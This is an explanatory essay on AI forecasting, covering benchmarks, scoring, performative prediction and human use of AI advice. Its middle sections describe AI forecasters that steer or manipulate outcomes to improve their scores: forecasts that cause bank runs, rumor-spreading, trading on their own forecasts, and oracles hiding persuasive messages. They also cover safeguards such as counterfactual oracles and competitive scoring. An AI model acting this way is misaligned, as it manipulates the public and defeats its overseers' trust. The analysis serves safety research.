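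According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), human forecasters only have to trust that every option has some chance of being chosen; they don't need to know the exact probabilities. But it would be hard to persuade anyone that a government might choose a policy it expected to be disastrous.

### Training an AI adviser

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses decision market scoring to train groups of programs that must choose between actions. Random choices are much easier to accept in this setting than in public policy, because a program can try a bad action thousands of times with little harm.

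A developer could avoid the incentive to steer in an AI forecaster that advises people by training it only on past decisions, which it could not have influenced. But past decision-makers had reasons for what they did, so their decisions are confounded. A model trained on them would learn what usually follows a choice, which may differ from what the choice causes. For instance, if governments mostly raise spending in slumps, the model could learn that higher spending is followed by a bad economy.

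Past randomized trials avoid both problems, because the forecaster could not have affected them and researchers assigned the treatments at random. These trials would make excellent training questions if their results didn't leak. But they cover medicine and some social programs far better than wars or interest rates, so a model trained on them might not be reliable on the decisions that matter most.

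Another approach is to ask for a recommendation instead of probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker who wants the highest expected value can give a single expert an incentive to recommend the best option, without making any choices at random. For example, the agency could reward the expert if the funded remedy works, and the expert would then recommend the vaccine. But an AI system trained this way would choose its answers for the results they bring about, which would make it an agent rather than a predictor.

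### How well AI systems handle conditional questions

Conditional forecasts are already easy to get. The FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic systems all offer them. There is much less evidence about how accurate the forecasts are.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander, who reported the result without figures, wrote that the systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and declined to guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. Parity with human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions is therefore weak evidence of parity on conditional ones. The institute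 was working on a new test.

History happens only once, which is a large part of the difficulty, so the institute's researchers turned to simulated worlds. They start from a saved world, either as it was or with one thing changed, rerun it many times with different random numbers, and count how often an event happens.

*ForecastBench-Sim* gave 24 language models conditional and causal questions. For the conditional questions, the researchers used FreeCiv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, with five computer-controlled civilizations. They ran eight games to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times to turn 210. A model read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast a later event, such as whether one civilization would capture a city from another. The researchers then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, for example that a civilization had lost at least three cities,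 and asked for a new forecast. They compared the new forecast with how often the event happened in the continuations where that fact was true.

The models did badly on these 400 conditional questions. The average squared difference between their forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.119, or a typical error of about 34 percentage points. No model beat a baseline that ignored the revealed fact and used the frequency of similar events in the other games. The baseline's average squared difference was 0.064, or a typical error of about 25 points.

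Much of this error had little to do with the revealed facts. Someone who knew the true probability at turn 60 and never updated it would have scored 0.015, so the models were mainly bad at forecasting the game itself. Their updates are better evidence of how they handle conditions. When a fact changed the true probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they were poor at judging how far to move, and on average their new forecasts were no more accurate than their old ones. They did worst, and updating increased their errors, when the fact was about the quantity they were forecasting, such as news of lost cities before a question about the number of cities.

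### Changing one thing and rerunning the world

The causal questions used Starsim, a program that simulates the spread of disease. Each simulated region had 5,000 people, and the model read a report on the first 20 days of an epidemic. The researchers added one sentence saying that on day 21 the region would vaccinate 25, 50 or 90% of its people with a vaccine that cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. The model forecast the number of new infections by day 40 or 60 as a range. The researchers then ran 1,000 continuations from the same saved day, with and without the vaccinations.

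The results were much better than in FreeCiv. On a scale where 0 means matching the simulator's range of outcomes, the models' average error was about 0.7. A baseline that ignored the vaccine had an error of 2.86, and all 23 models with complete answers beat it. All but one also did better than they would have by repeating their no-vaccine forecasts for the region, so they were using the information about the intervention. More capable models generally did better.

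This is encouraging but limited evidence of causal skill. The score measures how well a model predicts the number of infections after vaccination, not the effect of the vaccine itself. Suppose the true figures are 1,700 infections without the vaccine and 700 with it. A model that forecasts 2,000 and 1,000 correctly predicts that the vaccine prevents 1,000 infections, but it scores badly on both questions. Also, only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations at forecasting infections without a vaccine, although the report contained all the numbers the equations needed.

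The vaccine questions also lack the difficulties of causal forecasting in politics and economics, because the report described the intervention and its strength, and no hidden cause affected both the vaccination campaign and infections. A harder test would include the same event as both an observation and an intervention. In FreeCiv, for instance, researchers could ask a model what usually follows when two civilizations go to war, and what would follow if those two were forced into war. They could check the second answer by loading a saved game and forcing the war. A model that gave the same answer to both questions when the true answers differed would be confusing correlation with causation. The published tests used observed facts in one simulation and interventions in another, so they cannot detect this mistake.

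These results may also understate what current systems can do, because the researchers requested the lowest reasoning setting for each model that had one. When they raised the setting for seven models on 200 ordinary FreeCiv questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

### Mantic's 100,000 scenario forecasts

In November 2026, Mantic made about 100,000 conditional forecasts using the agent it had trained with Thinking Machines Lab. The agent forecast the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, under 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios. It made each forecast twice, once assuming the scenario happened and once assuming it didn't.

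An investor could use these forecasts to see which companies are most exposed to a particular shock, which would be too much work for any human team to research across the whole index. But the agent's good results on ordinary numerical questions don't measure how well it predicts a scenario's effect.

Some errors could be found immediately. If a scenario has a 20% chance, and a company's expected revenue is $90 billion if it happens and $100 billion if it doesn't, then the company's overall expected revenue must be 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 100 = $98 billion. An overall forecast of $100 billion would contradict the other two. This check would require Mantic's probability for each scenario, and it would work only for conditional forecasts, because causal forecasts don't have to average out this way when there is confounding.

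The forecasts can't be checked until the companies report their 2027 results, and checking them will require a precise definition of each scenario, fixed in advance. Half of the forecasts can't be scored because their conditions will turn out to be false. If each scenario has a 10% chance, about five of the 50 will happen. Those five would provide 5,000 scored forecasts that assumed a scenario would happen, but these would be much weaker evidence than 5,000 independent forecasts because they would all come from the same year and economy.

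The most useful test would compare companies within each scenario that happened. If oil prices jumped, Mantic could check whether the companies it expected to suffer most fell furthest below their baseline forecasts. It would have to repeat this over many scenarios and several years to learn how reliable the method is. Even a good record would support the forecasts more as conditional forecasts than as causal ones. A war that raised oil prices could also hurt airlines by closing airspace, and the results alone would not show how much of the damage came from oil prices.

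## Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can change an outcome directly, even if nobody uses it to choose between options. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably suffer a run, the forecast may be self-fulfilling, because depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause one. A health agency's warning of an epidemic may instead be self-defeating, because people may stay at home and prevent it. The warning is then more useful than if it had come true, since it helped prevent the epidemic.

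The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction and publish a forecast that would still come true.

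### Self-confirming forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term in its title for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

For a single event, let *p* be the published probability and *f*(*p*) the chance of the event once people have reacted to it. A forecast is self-confirming if

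$$f(p)=p$$

Before a coin toss, *f* is flat. The chance of heads is 50% whatever anyone announces, so 50% is the only self-confirming forecast.

If *f* is continuous (has no jumps), at least one self-confirming forecast must exist. The chance of the event can't be below 0 when the forecast is 0, or above 1 when the forecast is 1. The graph of *f* therefore starts on or above the line where the forecast equals the chance and ends on or below it, and because the graph has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 80% if the agency publishes a forecast of 0%, and falls steadily to 5% as the published forecast rises to 100%. A forecast of about 46% then confirms itself, because it causes enough caution to bring the chance down to 46%.

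If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no self-confirming forecast. Suppose the authorities close schools if the published chance of an epidemic is 50% or more, and otherwise do nothing. The actual chance is 5% if they close schools and 80% if they don't. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a more extreme example about Covid, in which the authorities' response fully determines the outcome.

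The forecaster could still achieve calibration by randomizing. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can find calibrated forecasts efficiently however people react, even if it doesn't know *f* in advance. In the epidemic example, the forecaster could randomly publish 49.9% six times in ten and 50% the other four. Epidemics would follow 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50% of the forecasts, so the forecasts as a group would look well calibrated. But the real risk would be 80% after each forecast of 49.9% and 5% after each forecast of 50%, and the authorities would fail to act 60% of the time. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass very demanding calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

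When a higher forecast makes an event much more likely, several different forecasts can be self-confirming. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with self-confirming forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. In a simpler version with two, a run has a 10% chance if the published figure is below 50% and a 99% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would each match the actual chance of a run once published, so a forecaster could honestly publish either.

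### Why a proper scoring rule fails

The two honest forecasts get very different scores. As before, lower Brier scores are better.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 49% | 10% | 0.2421 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

A forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing the run. This is also true under the log score, where a 99% forecast has an expected score of −0.056 and a 10% forecast has one of −0.325 (higher is better).

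The reason is visible in the formula that makes the Brier score proper. With *f*(*p*) in place of a fixed chance, the expected score is

$$\big(p-f(p)\big)^2+f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big)$$

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how uncertain the event is. The forecaster normally can't change the second term, but here they can reduce it by making the event more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the second "steering". The first term is zero for forecasts of both 10% and 99%, so the whole advantage of 99% comes from steering.

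The score rewards a forecaster for bringing about whichever outcome is easier to predict, whether or not people want it. If a reassuring forecast cut the chance of a run to 1% and an alarming one raised it to 90%, the forecaster would expect a better score by reassuring everyone.

The ability to steer the outcome can also lead a forecaster to exaggerate when only one forecast is self-confirming. Suppose a candidate gains from looking like a winner, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.475 + 0.25*p*. The self-confirming forecast is 63.3%, with an expected Brier score of 0.2322. A forecast of 70% raises the candidate's chance only to 65%, so it is wrong by five points, yet its expected score is better, at 0.2300. The error worsens the score, but moving the election further from an even contest improves it by more.

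Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming unless it is 0 or 100%. They also proved that, for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, this forecast's error is at most the steepness of *f* multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the election example, the limit is 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. For the number of colds in 2040, where one more published forecast has hardly any effect, the error would be negligible. The problem matters most for forecasts that many people read and act on quickly. The result also does not limit the error where *f* jumps, as it does in the bank example.

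### How training could produce influential forecasts

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a system built only to predict accurately that ends up interfering with the world in ways its makers didn't intend. For instance, its prediction that stocks will rise makes them rise. A real system could ignore its influence, its training could happen to select influential forecasts, or it could choose forecasts for their effects. Each possibility would require different conditions in training.

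A system that ignores its influence reports what would happen if nobody heard its forecast. It would give 10% for the bank, which happens to be self-confirming, and 80% for the epidemic, which the authorities would then make wrong by acting on it. Developers could get such a system by training it only on past events, in line with LawZero's rule of consequence invariance. But the training must not also teach it a broader aim, such as getting a good score by any means, which it might pursue differently once people read its answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists learning such an aim among the ways that performative prediction could arise.

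Even a system that ignores its influence can drift if developers keep retraining it, because the new data reflect its old forecasts. If each new election forecast matched the result that the last one produced, the forecasts would go from 50% to 60%, 62.5% and 63.1%, approaching the honest 63.3%. The epidemic forecasts would keep alternating between 80% and 5%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape, but it may not settle if any of their conditions fails. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), an earlier method that handles stronger reactions finds a stable random mixture of models, but only after developers have deployed many models.

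Retraining of this kind does not favor predictable outcomes, but the starting forecast could still determine whether the bank survives. In the newspaper example, forecasts that start below 60% move to 10%, and those that start above 60% move to 90%. A predictor could also make such revisions internally, without any concept of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a system that revises a forecast until it is consistent with what would follow from it. Keeping a system unaware of its own existence would therefore not be enough to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts.

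Training can favor forecasts that influence outcomes, even if no version of the system aims to influence anything. Suppose a company gives 100 versions to different customers and keeps the ten with the best scores, where lower is better. Versions that readily issue alarming bank forecasts cause runs and score 0.0099 on them, while cautious versions score 0.09. The company would keep the alarming versions, believing it had picked the most accurate ones. For this to happen, the versions must differ, people must act on their answers, and the resulting outcomes must count toward the scores. Hudson points out that economic competition between forecasters could have the same effect.

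Where a forecast settles also depends on the training method. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast toward it, so the election forecast stops at 63.3%. If a developer used reinforcement learning on live questions and published the forecasts during training, this could push the election forecast toward 70%, because the training would also reward the forecast's effect on voters. Projects such as AlphaBet avoid this by using events that are already over. In the bank example, even live reinforcement learning might stay at 10%, because the scores get much worse between 10% and 99%.

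A system that chooses forecasts for their effects would be an agent, because it would predict how people would react to each possible answer and publish the one with the best expected score. Training would have to produce a system that aims for a good score, takes into account that people will read its answer, and can predict their response. Developers might build in a search over possible answers, or a network might learn to do this search itself.

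One objection in the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* is that ordinary training weakens any part of a network that makes a worse forecast now so that later forecasts will be easier, because its present error counts against it. This is a good reason to doubt that such behavior would survive when developers score every forecast separately against past outcomes, but a weaker one if they reward a system for its total score over a long series of live questions.

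### Language models in a market that follows their forecasts

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a simulated market where the price depended on the models' own forecasts. Each market had six forecasters and ran for 50 rounds. The models earned more when their forecasts were closer to the price, which came from this rule:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{average forecast}+3}{1.05}$$

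The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so it was worth 3/0.05 = 60. The price is 60 if everyone always forecasts 60, but if everyone always forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, which is close enough to earn each forecaster 93% of the maximum reward. The reward for accuracy therefore gave the models only a weak incentive to bring an inflated price back down.

Some models settled on 60, while others produced bubbles like those people produced in the same experiment. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. When a market mixed different models, the same mixture could settle near 60 in one run and have repeated bubbles in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the models produced them on their own. Advanced models that normally forecast the asset's true value started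 to follow the trend when the others did, which could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile.

Following the trend is a sensible way to forecast a price that other trend-followers are setting, so a bubble can form without any forecaster trying to cause one. The experiment is weak evidence about whether training would favor manipulation, because the researchers did not retrain the models on their earnings. Each model's forecast also counted for only a sixth of the average, and the models didn't know the exact price rule.

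### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the reward for influence with a "counterfactual oracle". After the system answers, a random event determines whether people will read the answer. Usually they will, and the system shuts down with a reward of zero before they do. Occasionally the answer is "erased", so nobody reads it, and an automatic program waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

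The system can earn a reward only when no one reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if no one reads it. If depositors who see no forecast behave like those who see a low one, the system should predict a 10% chance of a bank run, and announcing 99% would worsen its score.

People then read forecasts of what would have happened if they hadn't read them. This may be what they need from a warning. For example, the authorities would learn that the chance of an epidemic is 80% unless they act on the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point, that someone who asks about future risks wants self-defeating predictions, which lead people to prevent the predicted harm.

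An investor might find the same forecasts misleading. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody read its forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, and the profit rose to 7.8 when people read it. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true when read. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those that people read.

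The design also makes feedback scarce. If the device erases 1% of answers, 10,000 questions provide only 100 scored forecasts, and users lose those 100 answers. The automatic program must measure the outcome without people's help, and the system must be unable to tamper with it. People also must not ask a second oracle the question whose answer they lost. If they did, the first oracle might predict their reaction to the second one's answer, and its forecast would again depend on how people respond to a forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the system's internal model of the world. People would lose no answers, but they would have to rely on that model to represent correctly what happens when nobody reads the forecast.

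Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to hide a persuasive message in an answer, but a single number is still enough to cause the bank run. They accept that the design works worst on questions where the oracle makes an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

### Changing the scoring rule

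Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a different proper scoring rule could keep forecasts honest while people still read every answer. They proved that, for yes-or-no events, a designer who knows any upper limit on how steep *f* can be can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired.

Under their rule, the penalty for a given mistake grows exponentially along the probability scale. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% but only a few cents near 50%. An AI model trained this way might forecast well only where the stakes were high. They proved that any rule with very small errors must have stakes that vary enormously in this way. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

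If there are several honest forecasts, such a rule also favors either the highest or the lowest. A designer who knew that bank runs were bad could choose the version that favors the lowest, but would then have to specify in advance which outcomes are desirable, which people often hope to avoid by using a pure predictor.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a simple model of prediction and identifies a class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in that model. Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response, for example the chance of an epidemic with and without school closures. If the forecast affects the epidemic only by changing the response, and nothing else influences both the response and the epidemic, each forecast has a definite right answer. But this brings back the problem of decision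 markets, where a forecaster can misreport the forecast for one option to steer people toward another.

Boeken and colleagues therefore propose a score that estimates only the first term of the formula above, the forecast's inaccuracy. It requires *n* comparable cases that all received the same forecast *p*. If the event happened in a share *p̂* of them, the estimate is

$$(\hat p-p)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

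Suppose 20 towns each receive a forecast of 80%, and 14 have an epidemic. The first part is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.0100 and the second is 0.21/19 = 0.0111, so the estimate is −0.0011. Subtracting the second part removes the contribution of luck on average, though it can make a single estimate slightly negative. The forecasts of 10% and 99% for the bank would both have an expected result of zero, so the forecaster would neither gain nor lose by causing a run. The method cannot be used for a single election, which supplies only one case.

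### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy is to score two or more predictors against each other. Each predictor's result is its score minus the average of the others' scores, so the results always add up to zero. An event that is easier to predict raises all their scores equally, so none of them gains an advantage.

The forecaster in the earlier example believes that a vaccine has a 60% chance of working and a nasal spray 10%, and it could improve its Brier score by claiming that the vaccine cannot work. If a rival reports both figures honestly, and the agency accepts the more favorable forecast for each remedy, the agency funds the vaccine. The liar's expected Brier score is then 0.60 and the honest rival's is 0.24, so the liar loses by 0.36. If both lied, the agency would fund the spray and they would tie, but either could win by telling the truth about the vaccine instead.

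Hudson proved that when the agency chooses this way, it funds the option it prefers in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own answers. Unlike Chen and colleagues' solution for decision markets, this method doesn't require the agency to choose a bad remedy at random. Hudson also proved that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this if it treats predictors, actions and outcomes symmetrically.

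The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information and that their forecasts affect the outcome only through the agency's choice. Competition can backfire if the forecasts influence the outcome in other ways. Suppose two forecasters publish 10% for the bank, and depositors react to the average. If one forecaster switches to 90%, the average rises to 50% and the chance of a run becomes 99%. That forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.018, against 0.802 for its rival, so it gains by making a run more likely. To use Hudson's method here, the forecasters would have to send their figures privately to a regulator, with a separate forecast for each action the regulator might take.

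Those actions must also be described in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying the meals, so the predictor could still influence which dish the professor orders. A list of actions this detailed can be enormous, but the number of comparisons needed to search it grows only with the logarithm of its length.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. To create the problem, Hudson trained the networks to account for how their forecasts changed the decision. With ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after some initial progress, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. Competition between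 two slightly different forecasts from the same network also removed manipulation the network had already learned, and did so faster than training where forecasts had no influence. This is encouraging evidence that the incentives work, but the test didn't involve language models or real events.

### Forecasters with a stake in the outcome

A forecaster that can also act has a more direct way to improve its score. Suppose an AI forecaster has an account on a social network. If it honestly forecasts a 10% chance of a run and does nothing else, its expected Brier score is 0.09. If it forecasts 100% and then spreads rumors that make the run certain, its score is a perfect 0. In 2009, well before the recent work on performative prediction, Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied how to avoid rewarding undesirable actions of this kind. The remedies for influential forecasts don't necessarily prevent such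 actions. Even a counterfactual oracle could cause the event it had predicted if it could still use the account while the automatic program waited to score its answer.

Money can create a much stronger incentive than a score. Suppose a forecaster buys 10,000 contracts at 10 cents each, for a total of $1,000, and each contract pays $1 if the bank suffers a run. The forecaster's expected profit is zero if it stays silent, but $8,900 if it publishes a 99% forecast and depositors react as before, because the contracts then pay $9,900 on average.

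The forecast would also be accurate, with an expected Brier score of 0.0099, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would rate this forecaster well above an honest one who said 10%. Accuracy checks would be better at catching a forecaster who published a false figure, sold the contracts when the price rose, and left the real chance of a run unchanged. A company that trades on its own forecasts should therefore disclose its positions when it publishes them.

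The most direct way to test whether forecasts influence outcomes is to withhold some of them at random. If bank runs followed nearly all of the published forecasts that gave a 99% chance of a run, but only about a tenth of the unpublished ones, publication would be causing most of the runs in the published group. Ten forecasts of each kind would be enough to show a difference that large. The test is harder to justify for epidemics, where withholding a forecast could deprive people of a life-saving warning.

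## What better forecasts are worth to a decision-maker

A forecast helps a decision-maker only if it might lead them to choose differently. Its value is how much that different choice improves the result they can expect.

Suppose a town can put up a flood barrier each year for $10 million, and the barrier would prevent a flood loss of $100 million. If the chance of a flood is 8%, the town expects to lose 0.08 × $100 million = $8 million without the barrier. That is less than the barrier costs, so the town shouldn't build it. Building makes sense only when the chance of a flood is above 10%.

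Now suppose a well-calibrated forecaster says 30% in about 21% of years and 2% in the others. The town builds when it hears 30%, at a cost of 10. When it hears 2%, it doesn't build and loses 2 on average. Its expected loss is

$$0.214\times 10+0.786\times 2\approx 3.7$$

The forecasts are therefore worth 8 − 3.7 = 4.3 a year. Someone who knew the future would build only in the 8% of years with a flood, for an expected cost of 0.8, so no forecaster could be worth more than 7.2. In general, the value of a forecast *f* is

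$$V=\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)]-\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)\mid f]\Big]$$

where *L*(*a*) is the loss from taking action *a*. If the forecaster's figures never went above 10%, the town would never build, and the forecasts would be worth nothing to it.

A forecast that people trust too much can have negative value. If the forecaster knew nothing and said 30% in 21% of years, chosen at random, the town would waste money on barriers, and its expected loss would rise from 8 to 8.4.

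### Why a Brier score doesn't show what a forecast is worth

The table compares three well-calibrated forecasters. The Brier column shows how much each one improves on always saying 8%.

| What the forecaster says | Brier improvement | Value if the barrier costs 10 | Value if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% in half of years, 4% in the rest | 0.0016 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10% in four years out of five, 0% in the rest | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.4 |
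| 30% in 21% of years, 2% in the rest | 0.0132 | 4.3 | 0 |

Forecasts of 12% and 4% have the same average Brier score as forecasts of 10% and 0%, but which pair is more useful depends on the price of the barrier. A barrier that costs 2 is worth building unless the chance of a flood is below 2%, so only the 0% forecast changes the decision. Forecasts of 30% and 2% improve the Brier score eight times as much but are worthless to a town with this barrier, because neither is below 2%. A small gain in accuracy can therefore be worth more than a large one if only the small gain moves a forecast across the point where the decision changes.

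*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses a stricter test, which the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1951. One calibrated forecaster is at least as useful as another for every possible decision if its forecasts have the same average but are spread out enough that mixing them could produce the other's forecasts. Forecasts of 30% and 2% pass this test against forecasts of 12% and 4%, but not against forecasts of 10% and 0%.

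### What changes when forecasts are cheap

A forecast is worth buying if its expected value exceeds its cost. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the cost of a human team at tens of thousands of dollars for weeks of research, while FutureSearch's forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8. If a forecast has a one in twenty chance of changing a decision, the new choice has to be worth at least $160 more than the original to justify paying $8, and at least $400,000 more to justify paying $20,000. Many decisions made by small charities, local governments and families have stakes between those two figures.

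Low cost also makes it practical to ask follow-up questions. After its forecast about colds, FutureSearch's system suggested looking at a smaller reduction by 2035, or comparing nasal sprays, vaccines and air cleaning. A person could ask the system all of these questions in an afternoon, but would have to commission a human panel again for each one. De Neufville thinks this could matter more than accuracy, because decision-makers need to explore many alternatives and find out what would make each outcome more likely.

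The fee is only part of a forecast's cost, because someone also has to define the question, check the answer and get it to the person who decides. If that takes ten hours of staff time at $50 an hour, an $8 forecast costs $508. Cheap forecasts help most when the person asking can also make the decision.

### What people do with an AI forecast

Most experiments measure whether AI help makes people's forecasts more accurate, not whether it improves their decisions. The best-known one, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In November 2023, it asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that December. Some people had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that was told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model, but told to be overconfident and ignore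 base rates. The control group had a weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

The good assistant reduced errors by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately bad one reduced them by 28%. The bad assistant was ahead only because of a question about Bitcoin, without which the reductions were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one. When the researchers asked the bad assistant directly about the refugees, its answer was 471% too high, but its users were no less accurate on that question than the control group. Either they discounted its worst answers or the control group's own guesses were just as far off.

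The main comparison was between people using different assistants, so it doesn't show whether the people added anything to what GPT-4 Turbo would have forecast alone. That question matters more now that the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as top humans on short-range questions.

People often give AI advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, or never look at it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager and make forecasts before and after receiving advice. Even after seeing recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first guess about a third of the weight. When getting a second AI's advice took an extra step, some people didn't try to get it, and others tried but failed.

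Whether a third of the weight is too much to give a person depends on what the person knows that the AI doesn't. Suppose the person's typical error is twice the AI's. If their errors are independent, giving the person a third of the weight makes the average squared error 11% lower than the AI's alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same weighting makes it 33% higher.

People also tend to count the same evidence twice. For example, someone who has read an article may become more confident when an AI that has read the same article agrees with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect. In its model, when a person and an AI have mostly the same information, it is always better to let one of them decide alone than to show the person the AI's advice.

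In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from an image whether someone was over 21, and an AI told them which answer was more likely. They were slow to revise their first opinion and responded differently to advice that confirmed it than to advice that contradicted it. The AI gave no probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving one would have worked better.

Some people defer to a prediction without evidence that it is accurate. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose between a guaranteed dollar plus a box and the box alone. They were told that an AI had predicted their choice and that the contents of the box depended on the prediction. Between 42% and 45% gave up the dollar, substantially more than when a random wheel determined the contents. In another experiment in the paper, predictions by human experts had a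 slightly larger effect, so the deference isn't limited to AI.

Working with AI forecasts could also improve people's own judgment. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested this with 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practiced with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system, a second saw a well-calibrated version, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. A well-calibrated system that is nearly always right has to give probabilities close to 0 or 100%, and novices already used extreme figures too often. However, the cautious probabilities would have been the wrong ones for deciding how far to trust the AI.

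### Adding an AI to forecasts people already have

Many decision-makers already have a market price or an expert estimate, so what matters to them is how much an AI adds. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied this with 4,974 resolved questions and four fairly weak models that had no search tools. If *g* is the existing forecast and *f* is the model's, the combined forecast is

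$$h=g+\lambda\,(f-g)$$

The best λ and the resulting improvement in the Brier score are

$$\lambda^{*}=-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(g-y)]}{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]},\qquad \text{improvement}=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(g-y)]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]}$$

where *y* is the outcome. The top of each fraction measures whether the model's disagreements tend to point toward what happens. A model can be worse overall and still pass this test.

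The best of these models had a Brier score of 0.0946, worse than the 0.0757 of the existing forecasts after recalibration, but combining them improved the score to 0.0732. The models helped most where few people had forecast. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, the average weight on the models was 0.20, so a market price of 70% and a model forecast of 55% would combine to give 67%. In the quarter with the most participants, the weight was 0.03, and the same two forecasts would give 69.6%. On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

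Showing the models the existing forecast first roughly halved what they could add. This is a good reason to collect forecasts separately before combining them, and probably to have people write down their own estimate before seeing the AI's.

The test was a backtest, and in a smaller set of later questions the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero. Tiwari and colleagues caution that a better Brier score doesn't show that anyone would make better decisions. Their score improved by about 0.0025. For the town with the expensive barrier, a smaller improvement of 0.0016 was worth either a million dollars a year or nothing.

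### When everyone consults the same systems

If ten towns use ten independent forecasters, and each misses one flood in five, then in a year when all ten towns flood, the chance that every forecaster misses is about one in ten million. If the towns share one forecaster with a fault that affects every river, that chance could be one in five. The average town misses no more floods than before, but when all ten are caught unprepared, they can't help each other.

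Consulting several AI systems may not restore much independence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 old Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%.

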